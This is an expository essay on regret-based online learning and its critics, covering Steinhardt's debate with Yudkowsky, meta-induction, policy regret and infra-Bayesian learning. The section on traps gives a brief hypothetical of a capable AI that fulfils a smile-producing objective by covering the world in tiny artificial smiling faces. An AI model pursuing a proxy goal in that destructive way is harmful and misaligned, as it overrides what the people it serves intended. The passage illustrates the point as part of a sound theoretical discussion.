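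The learner in Wei et al. adapts to a different kind of easy sequence, in which losses change little from round to round. Before each choice, it adjusts its weights as if the previous round's losses were about to repeat. With full feedback and a fixed number of options, its regret is of order √(ΓΛ) + Γ, where Γ is the number of periods between changes and Λ is the total variance of the losses. If the losses are as noisy as coin flips, Λ is proportional to T and the bound is again of order √(ΓT).

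This learner has no advantage when its prediction for the next round is poor. When outcomes alternate, for example, the previous losses are always the reverse of the next ones, and the bound returns to order √T. Setting the learner's rate also requires the values of Γ and Λ. A version without this requirement has slightly larger bounds.

With bandit feedback there is more to gain. If one option is better than the rest by a fixed margin and losses are drawn independently from fixed distributions, a specialised learner can keep its regret to order ln T, whereas EXP3 guarantees only order √T. Xu and Zeevi aim for both guarantees with a version of Thompson sampling that needs no prior on the environment. In each round, the method constructs a belief about the environment under which its current choice probabilities would have high regret and reveal little about the best option. It then updates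 that belief by Bayes' rule using the observed loss, and chooses each option in the next round with the updated probability that it is the best.

For N options, its expected regret is at most √((N/2 + 2)T ln N) against any oblivious adversary. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 401, compared with 679 for the EXP3 bound above. In the paper's simulations, the method also performs about as well as Thompson sampling when the environment is fixed, and better than restarted algorithms when it changes. The theorem establishes neither result, because it bounds regret only against the best fixed option and gives the same √T rate for easy sequences as for hard ones.

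## Whether worst-case regret is a good standard of rational decision

The regret bounds are undisputed, but people disagree about whether a rational decision-maker should care about them. One long exchange took place in 2014 in the comments on Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, and several other readers defended the Bayesian side.

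### A guarantee without a true model

Steinhardt compares the assumptions and guarantees of Bayesian and low-regret methods. The Bayesian guarantee requires that the data come from the prior. He doubts that this is often true, and he finds the assumption hard to interpret because it can be difficult to see how a prior behaves. Since Bayesian methods often work anyway, he suspects that they rely on some other assumption that nobody has spelled out. A low-regret method assumes only that at least one strategy on its list predicts well, and it guarantees a loss at most slightly above that strategy's.

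Low regret ensures good predictions only if some expert predicts well, though the regret bound holds even if every expert is bad. We can also check afterwards whether some expert did predict well. After 10,000 rounds, we can count the best expert's mistakes, but no such count can establish that the data came from a particular prior.

The list of strategies can be very long. Steinhardt's includes every computer program, which makes the learner a rival to Solomonoff induction, a Bayesian mixture over all programs that gives shorter ones more weight. If a program starts with weight w and losses lie between 0 and 1, exponential weights has a regret to that program of at most ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8. For a 100-bit program with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and η = √(8/T), the regret is at most about 25,000 over a million rounds, or 0.025 per round. Nobody could run this learner or Solomonoff induction, because no general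 procedure can tell which programs will ever produce a forecast.

### Bayes as the background theory

Yudkowsky replies that Bayesianism is meant to be the theory that explains why algorithms work, not a toolbox of algorithms, so any successful frequentist method should have a Bayesian explanation. He would abandon it only if its rules gave wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and a well-calibrated prior.

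Steinhardt's main example doesn't meet that test. The task is to recover a million numbers, of which only 100 are nonzero, from 10,000 weighted sums. An exact Bayesian calculation is intractable, but choosing the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values almost always recovers the right numbers. For Yudkowsky, this is just a fast way to get an answer that a Bayesian with unlimited computing power would also reach.

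Exponential weights is a better test of his claim. Under 0–1 loss, its update is Bayes' rule for a model in which one expert is reliable and errs independently in each round with probability 1/(1 + e^η). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.043, which corresponds to an error rate of 48.9%. The learner does not need to believe this error rate, which comes from the regret bound and changes with the number of rounds. A Bayesian who did believe the model would follow the weighted majority, which an adversary could exploit, instead of drawing an expert at random. The Bayesian account therefore reproduces the weights but does not explain the learning rate or the randomness, and the regret guarantee depends on both.

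Terenin and Negrea's prior over the adversary's future actions comes closer to an explanation. But a Bayesian with the coin-tossing prior is indifferent between the guesses, so the reason to randomise comes from considering the worst case, not from the prior.

### Coherence and the complete-class theorem

Yudkowsky also appeals to several theorems that seem to single out Bayesian reasoning. One is the Dutch book argument. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and so will pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend 1.2, get back 1, and lose 0.2 whatever the weather. People who can't be exploited in this way are called coherent, and their beliefs obey the laws of probability.

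Steinhardt would rather match reality than be internally consistent. He compares the demand for consistency to telling a trader with a profitable program to stop and check that no subset of its trades loses money. Yudkowsky answers that if a method inherently permits Dutch books, some of its answers must be wrong.

This dispute matters less for regret than it may seem, because forecasters with low regret can be coherent too. Any fixed rule that turns past outcomes into a probability for the next one also defines a probability for every whole sequence, so no finite set of bets at its prices loses on every sequence. The Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster and fixed share are both coherent, and so is the learner in the running example, even though on the alternating sequence it sets a price of only about 0.32 on the outcome that occurs. A gambler who buys a ticket on that outcome in every round gains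 about 0.68 each time, so the learner's losses on this sequence grow without limit. Coherence allows this because it is not a Dutch book, as the same gambler would lose money if the outcomes stopped alternating.

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. By the complete-class theorem, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior, under suitable conditions. Steinhardt replies that this identifies all the "local optima" but gives no way to choose among them. One reader agrees with the underlying point but objects to the word "local", because the theorem involves no notion of nearness.

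The earlier choice between trusting a pattern, hedging and buying insurance illustrates the theorem. Each of the three is best for some probability that the pattern holds, so all three are admissible. The theorem excludes tossing a coin to decide between trusting and insuring, because hedging has a lower expected loss in both cases (2 and 7, compared with 3 and 8).

In repeated guessing under 0–1 loss, the theorem excludes no rule because every rule is admissible, including one that keeps guessing 0 after a thousand 1s. All rules have the same average loss over the 2ᵀ possible sequences, so a rule that does better than another on one sequence must do worse on some other sequence.

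Minimising worst-case regret has its own coherence problem, because adding an option we would not choose can change which of the others we prefer. Suppose the decision-maker can also bet against the pattern, losing 12 if it holds and 0 if it breaks.

| Option | Loss if the pattern holds | Loss if it breaks | Worst-case regret before | Worst-case regret after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
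| Hedge | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Insure | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bet against | 12 | 0 | – | 12 |

The best choice changes from hedging to insuring, even though nobody takes the new bet. Someone who minimises expected loss never switches like this. The weaker requirement of sublinear regret doesn't produce such reversals, because a learner that keeps up with every expert on a longer list also keeps up with every expert on a shorter one.

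Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni conclude more generally from theorems of this kind that anyone who avoids dominated strategies behaves as if they had some prior, but that this prior may be unrelated to their beliefs and they need not calculate with it. For example, someone could represent their beliefs by a set of probability distributions, use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to find the permissible plans, and pick one of these by minimax regret. They would still never accept a sure loss. On this view, Bayesians can't use coherence to argue against such a procedure, but coherence isn't a reason to adopt it either.

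### Average cases, traps and unseen losses

One reader of Steinhardt's essay regards a worst-case bound as only a convenient substitute for expected performance. The bounds for the deterministic and randomised versions of weighted majority differ only by a constant factor, so the reader would use the deterministic one, expecting it to do better on average. Steinhardt asks which distribution the average refers to. The reader answers that it is the actual distribution of the experts, their accuracy and the events, though this distribution is hard to compute.

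This answer does not help a learner who doesn't know that distribution and has only a prior to use instead. The constant factor also matters. If the best of ten experts is wrong in 40% of 10,000 rounds, the randomised learner makes at most about 4,107 mistakes on average. The bound for the deterministic learner is about 8,400, which is more than the 5,000 mistakes expected from tossing a coin.

Another reader objects, more carefully, that a worst-case method will perform worse than it could when we have strong prior information that is difficult to build into it. Steinhardt replies that some information is easier to express in a worst-case method than in a prior, and that a penalty on complicated models can often replace a prior. In repeated prediction, including the Bayesian as one of the experts also avoids most of the loss, as it did in the running example. The objection is therefore strongest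 when there are few rounds.

The objection to worst-case regret is stronger still when a single mistake can be final. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that has always produced smiles by making people happy, and then becomes capable enough to cover the world in tiny artificial smiling faces. Nobody could have predicted this from its past behavior. Steinhardt sketches a remedy in which the AI can always consult its programmers for a small fixed penalty, but he admits that the details are missing and accepts that no guarantee is possible here without assumptions. For any program that describes the world so far, a slightly longer one describes it equally well but predicts that the next action will be disastrous. A Bayesian gives such programs a low prior probability, which Steinhardt thinks ignores the problem instead of solving it.

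Clifton and DiGiovanni add that a learner can't adapt to losses it never observes. For instance, they want to know whether an intervention on an advanced AI system prevents a catastrophe, but they can observe only proxies for this. Low regret on the proxies helps only if the proxies are good, and we can't establish that from the regret bound. These objections don't weaken the case for using worst-case regret to judge a daily forecast that we can score the next day, but the standard offers little help with a decision we make once and cannot score.

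### What the choice of comparators assumes

The reader who pointed out that the bound becomes useless when every strategy is a comparator also concludes that the method needs assumptions about the world as much as a Bayesian does, but puts them in the list of models instead of the prior. The reader considers the method less flexible too, because a list can only include or exclude a model, while a prior can give it any weight.

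Steinhardt agrees that progress requires assumptions about structure. He is impressed that the bound holds for correlated or even adversarial data, and when none of the models is true. The reader replies that if the data are adversarial to every model on the list, the learner will stay within the bound but still make useless predictions.

Exponential weights can start with any weights, so the reader is wrong about flexibility. The reader's main point is correct, but the two approaches require different things of their models. If 90% of the outcomes are 1s, "always guess 1" is a good comparator even if it is a poor theory of what produces them. The Bayesian guarantee of the best average performance holds only if the prior describes how the data arose. Ryabko's theorems show that this difference can also affect which models we should include.

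A third reader finds the standard unambitious. No single question on a school test predicts college grades well, but the number of correct answers predicts them much better, so matching the best question isn't enough. Steinhardt replies that the comparators can include combinations of predictors. Competing with larger combinations requires more data. To get within ε of the best combination of k out of n predictors, the learner needs on the order of k ln n/ε² rounds. For combinations of all n, it needs on the order of n/ε². With 1,000 predictors and ε = 0.05, this is about 14,000 rounds for combinations of five and 400,000 for combinations of all 1,000, ignoring constants.

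### Using regret to justify induction

Clifton and DiGiovanni also question the habit of doing whatever has worked before. Past success is a reason to trust a method only if the causes of that success will continue. If we defend the belief that they will continue by citing that belief's own past success, we face a regress. They conclude that we must at some point rely on principles that no track record supports, such as Occam's razor.

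This is a version of David Hume's problem of induction, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses regret bounds to answer it. His programme, which he set out in a 2019 book, is called meta-induction. The argument has four steps:

1. No method of prediction succeeds in every possible world, so we should not try to show that induction must succeed.
2. A learner can weight the available methods by their past success. On every sequence, its average loss will in the long run be no higher than that of the best of those methods. This is a theorem, and it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past.
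3. It is therefore reasonable to weight methods by their success.
4. Ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far, so this weighting gives us a reason to use it.

The theorem alone does not favour ordinary induction. Suppose one expert predicts whichever outcome has been more common, or 0 in a tie, and another always predicts the opposite. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the first expert is always wrong, so the second is always right. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's regret is at most 59, so it must come to rely almost entirely on the second expert, which predicts against past frequencies. Whether step 4 supports ordinary induction thus depends on what has worked in our world. The theorem limits the total loss from relying on methods that later fail, but it does not imply that the leading method will do well in the next round.

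In *Adaptive algorithms for meta-induction*, a survey of algorithms for this programme, Ortner points out that the learner's forecast is an average of the experts' predictions, which may not itself be a possible event. Schurz's solution is to use a group of forecasters. If the weight on outcome 1 is 0.7, 70 out of 100 forecasters predict 1, and the group's average loss matches the weighted average. Another difficulty is that the programme needs a loss function that gives a natural distance between events, which is hard to find when the programme is meant to cover every kind of induction.

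Adding up losses may also be the wrong way to judge scientists, because their latest hypothesis matters more to us than their earlier mistakes. Simple regret measures only how good the final recommendation is. But as Ortner notes, this measure makes sense only if a stable distribution governs the world, an assumption that Schurz wanted to avoid.

Ortner's main argument is that a worst-case guarantee should be joined by adaptivity, the ability to do better when the problem is easy. If one expert is better than the rest and losses are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, simply following the expert with the best record has bounded regret. On other sequences it has linear regret. One way to get both kinds of protection is (A,B)-Prod, an algorithm by Sani and colleagues (2014) that combines a safe learner A with a learner B that does well in easy cases:

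1. Give A a small weight η and B the weight 1 − η.
2. In each round, use the weighted average of their choices, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.
3. Multiply A's weight by 1 + η(ℓ_B − ℓ_A), where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the losses in that round. Never change B's weight.

The total weight starts at 1 and changes each round by a factor of at most e^(η(ℓ_B − m)), where ℓ_B is B's loss and m is the combined learner's expected loss. Since the total never falls below B's weight, the regret to B is at most −ln(1 − η)/η, which is below 1.4 for any η up to one half. At the recommended η, the regret to A is at most 2√(T ln T), or 607 over 10,000 rounds.

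Suppose B is the learner from the running example and A uses exponential weights on the two constant guesses. If the HMM is correct, the combination makes at most about 2,441 mistakes on average, compared with 2,440 for the HMM learner alone. On the alternating sequence it makes at most about 5,670. Treating the HMM's guess as one of three equal experts gave bounds of 2,514 and 5,074 in the same two cases. Which method to choose depends on how much we trust the HMM, so prior belief is still useful even when no guarantee depends on it.

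Algorithms can also adapt to change. Ortner describes one he developed with Auer and Gajane for bandits whose reward distributions change S times. It detects the changes without needing S as an input, and with K options its regret over T rounds is of order √(SKT ln T).

### When the learner's choices change the sequence

Regret scores every strategy on the same outcomes, so it can be misleading when an opponent responds to the learner. An example is a repeated game in which two players each cooperate or defect. The table shows the learner's loss for each pair of choices.

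| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 0.3 | 1 |
| Learner defects | 0 | 0.7 |

The opponent plays tit for tat: it cooperates in round 1 and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner who always defects therefore loses about 0.7 per round, but it has no static regret, because always cooperating would have been worse against an opponent who kept defecting. A learner who always cooperates loses only 0.3 per round, but its static regret is 0.3 per round, because the opponent always cooperated and defecting against those moves would have brought no loss.

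In this game, a learner with sublinear regret must end up in the worse position. Whatever the opponent does in a round, defecting loses 0.3 less than cooperating, so the learner's regret relative to "always defect" is 0.3 times the number of rounds in which it cooperates. If its regret is sublinear, the share of rounds in which it cooperates must approach zero, and its average loss against tit for tat approaches 0.7.

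Policy regret corrects the comparison. Write the loss in round t as ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ), since it may depend on all the learner's choices so far. The policy regret is

Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min over a of Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a).

The second sum is the learner's total loss if it had chosen a from the beginning, including the effect of those choices on the opponent. Static regret instead uses Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a), which changes only the current choice. Against tit for tat, always defecting has a policy regret of about 0.4 per round, and always cooperating has none.

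Okumura (2025), in *Robust Online Learning with Private Information*, credits policy regret to Arora and colleagues (2012), who also showed that no meaningful bound is possible against an unrestricted opponent. For example, the opponent can secretly make one of two moves a trap. If the learner opens with that move, it loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. The learner cannot know which opening is safe, so for at least one choice of trap its expected policy regret over T rounds is about T/2 or more. Static regret takes no account of such irreversible mistakes. It is zero here because both moves always have the same loss after the opening.

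Arora and colleagues do obtain bounds for opponents with limited memory. Suppose the opponent remembers only the learner's last move and otherwise follows a plan fixed in advance. The learner can divide 10,000 rounds into 400 blocks of 25 and use EXP3 to choose one move to repeat throughout each block. After the first round of a block, its losses are the same as if it had always played that move, so it ignores the first round when updating EXP3. By the earlier bound for EXP3, its policy regret is at most about 1,200, including up to 400 for the ignored rounds. Against tit for tat, its expected loss is at most about 4,200, compared with about 7,000 for always defecting.

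### A seller who learns what the buyer will pay

Okumura studies an opponent who profits from the learner's low regret. The learner is a buyer with a fixed private value for an item offered in every round. The opponent is a seller who knows the buyer's algorithm but not the buyer's value. In the simplest case, the seller posts a price and the buyer accepts or refuses.

Okumura proves that against any algorithm with sublinear static regret, a seller can eventually earn nearly the buyer's full value per round, leaving the buyer with almost nothing. Suppose the value is either 0.3 or 0.4:

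1. The seller charges 0.35 for a long initial period. A buyer with value 0.4 gives up 0.05 with every refusal, so low regret requires it to accept most of the time. A buyer with value 0.3 loses 0.05 with every purchase, so it must mostly refuse.
2. The seller infers the value from these responses.
3. For the rest of the game, the seller charges slightly less than that value. Buying still gives a small gain, so low regret requires the buyer to keep buying.

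In a long enough game, the initial period can be long enough to reveal the buyer's value and still be a negligible part of the whole. A buyer with value 0.4 who refused every price above 0.2 would do much better, since a seller who knew this rule would charge 0.2. But that buyer would have linear regret if the price stayed at 0.35, because always buying would gain 0.05 per round. The buyer's willingness to accept regret on some price sequences prevents the seller from choosing them.

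Several standard bandit algorithms have low regret only when the environment is stationary. Okumura finds that three of them, including the upper-confidence-bound rule, are also vulnerable to full extraction if the buyer has enough possible actions.

Okumura's alternative is an algorithm called Explore-Exploit-Punish. The buyer first tries each action many times and records a range for its average result. It then uses the best action and keeps checking that the results stay within the range. If they don't, it stops buying for good. In a game of a million rounds, a seller can keep the average price 0.1 above the recorded range for only about 2,800 rounds before the buyer quits, so the seller does best by setting a single price based on its prior. If the buyer is equally likely to value the item at 0.3 or 0.4, a price of 0.3 always sells and earns 0.3, while a price of 0.4 sells half the time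 and earns 0.2 on average. The seller therefore charges 0.3, and a buyer who values the item at 0.4 gains 0.1 per round.

This protection makes the buyer less robust to ordinary change. If the price rises from 0.1 to 0.2 because costs have gone up, a buyer with value 0.4 still gains 0.2 from each purchase. But the algorithm treats the rise as manipulation and gives up that gain forever. Its regret guarantee covers only stationary environments, so the buyer has to decide whether it is more worried about a strategic seller or a changing market.

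### Models that leave part of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to keep models and learning without assuming that any model describes the world completely. A model assigns each action a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. In each round nature may choose any distribution from the set, and its choice can depend on the round and on the learner's past actions. The model only has to place correct limits on what nature does.

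In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), the value of an action under a model is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the model's set for that action. The model's value V is the highest of these over all actions. The learner has a list of models but isn't told which are true. Over T rounds, its regret to a true model is TV minus the learner's expected total reward when nature behaves in the worst way the model allows.

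For example, suppose a model allows option A to give a reward of 1 with any probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and option B with any probability between 0.5 and 0.6. The values of A and B are 0.4 and 0.5, so V is 0.5, and the learner has to earn an average of nearly 0.5. If A's probability is actually 0.9 in every round, always choosing A would earn an average of about 0.9, but the learner doesn't have to match that. If the list also contains a model in which A's probability is at least 0.8, that model is also true in that case, and the learner has to earn nearly 0.8.

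The choice of models therefore matters as much here as the choice of comparators did before. If the only model allows every distribution, V is the lowest possible reward and every learner meets the standard. With a richer list of models, the learner can discover which limits hold and exploit them, so it avoids the excessive caution of a learner that only minimises worst-case loss.

When there are few options, existing algorithms already meet the new standard. The option with the highest worst-case value earns at least V per round on average, whatever nature does, and EXP3 earns nearly as much as any single option. The new theory is needed when there are too many options to try each one, or when each decision is a plan for a whole episode.

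Planning by episodes also lets the learner take some reactions into account. In the game against tit for tat, suppose the learner either cooperates or defects throughout each episode of 100 rounds. Cooperating loses at most 30.7 per episode, even if the opponent begins by punishing an earlier defection, while defecting loses at least 69.3. A learner whose model includes these limits has to cooperate in nearly every episode to keep its regret low. This works for the same reason as the blocks did. Reactions that outlast an episode must still fall within the model's limits.

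Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for such learners. For episodes of H steps in a problem with S states and A actions, their bound over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), apart from logarithmic factors. The previous bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). With H = 10, S = 5, A = 3 and a million episodes, the new bound comes to about 0.19 per episode and the previous one to about 2.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. They don't use regret relative to the best action in hindsight because in some problems of this kind that regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

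In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) look for a case that a computer can handle. They are motivated partly by the grain of truth problem. Suppose Alice and Bob play a known game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Alice's strategy is in the class, Bob's may therefore have to be outside it, which would make Alice's assumption false. A model that only limits what the other player does can still be true.

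In their setting, the learner picks a point in a ball and sees an outcome in another ball. Unknown linear equations limit what the average outcome can be for each choice, and nature can do anything within those limits. A simple version of the learner works as follows:

1. Keep a set of average outcomes that seem possible for each choice. This set starts very small.
2. If some choice has no possible outcomes in the set, try it. Otherwise, pick the choice whose worst outcome in the set is best. Because the set is too small, this worst case tends to look better than it really is.
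3. Repeat the choice for n rounds and average the outcomes, which reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
4. If the average lies outside the set, enlarge the set to include it.

If the average lies inside the set, the learner has earned at least about as much as it expected. If the average lies outside, the learner has discovered something new, which can happen only about ln n times. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is therefore of order n + T/√n, which is of order T^(2/3) when n is about T^(2/3). The learner never has to discover outcomes that nature could produce but doesn't.

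A refined version runs in polynomial time and has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on this rate, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits as a special case. But Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them is unlikely.

Updating a set of distributions raises another problem. Suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells us whether it is yellow. We win if it is, and otherwise we win only if we correctly guess whether it is red or black. Before the draw, planning to guess black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportions, while planning to guess red may win with a probability as low as 1/3. But if we hear that the ball isn't yellow and apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, red has a probability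 of at least 1/3, while black may have a probability of zero. Judging by the worst case, we then abandon the plan to guess black and guess red instead.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this reversal by recording what we would have won in the cases now ruled out. It stores this as an additional number with each distribution, here the distribution's probability of yellow. Adding that number to the unnormalised probability of black gives 2/3 for every distribution, so we still guess black.

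In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It handles simple decision problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents in an environment whose uncertainty can't be described by a probability. It also made the best choice in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty based on how it expects the agent to choose.

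Aryal and colleagues thus show that an agent can carry out the updates and plan with them. Their comparison is less informative about whether people should adopt the standard, since an agent designed to maximise its worst-case reward has an obvious advantage on a test of worst-case performance.
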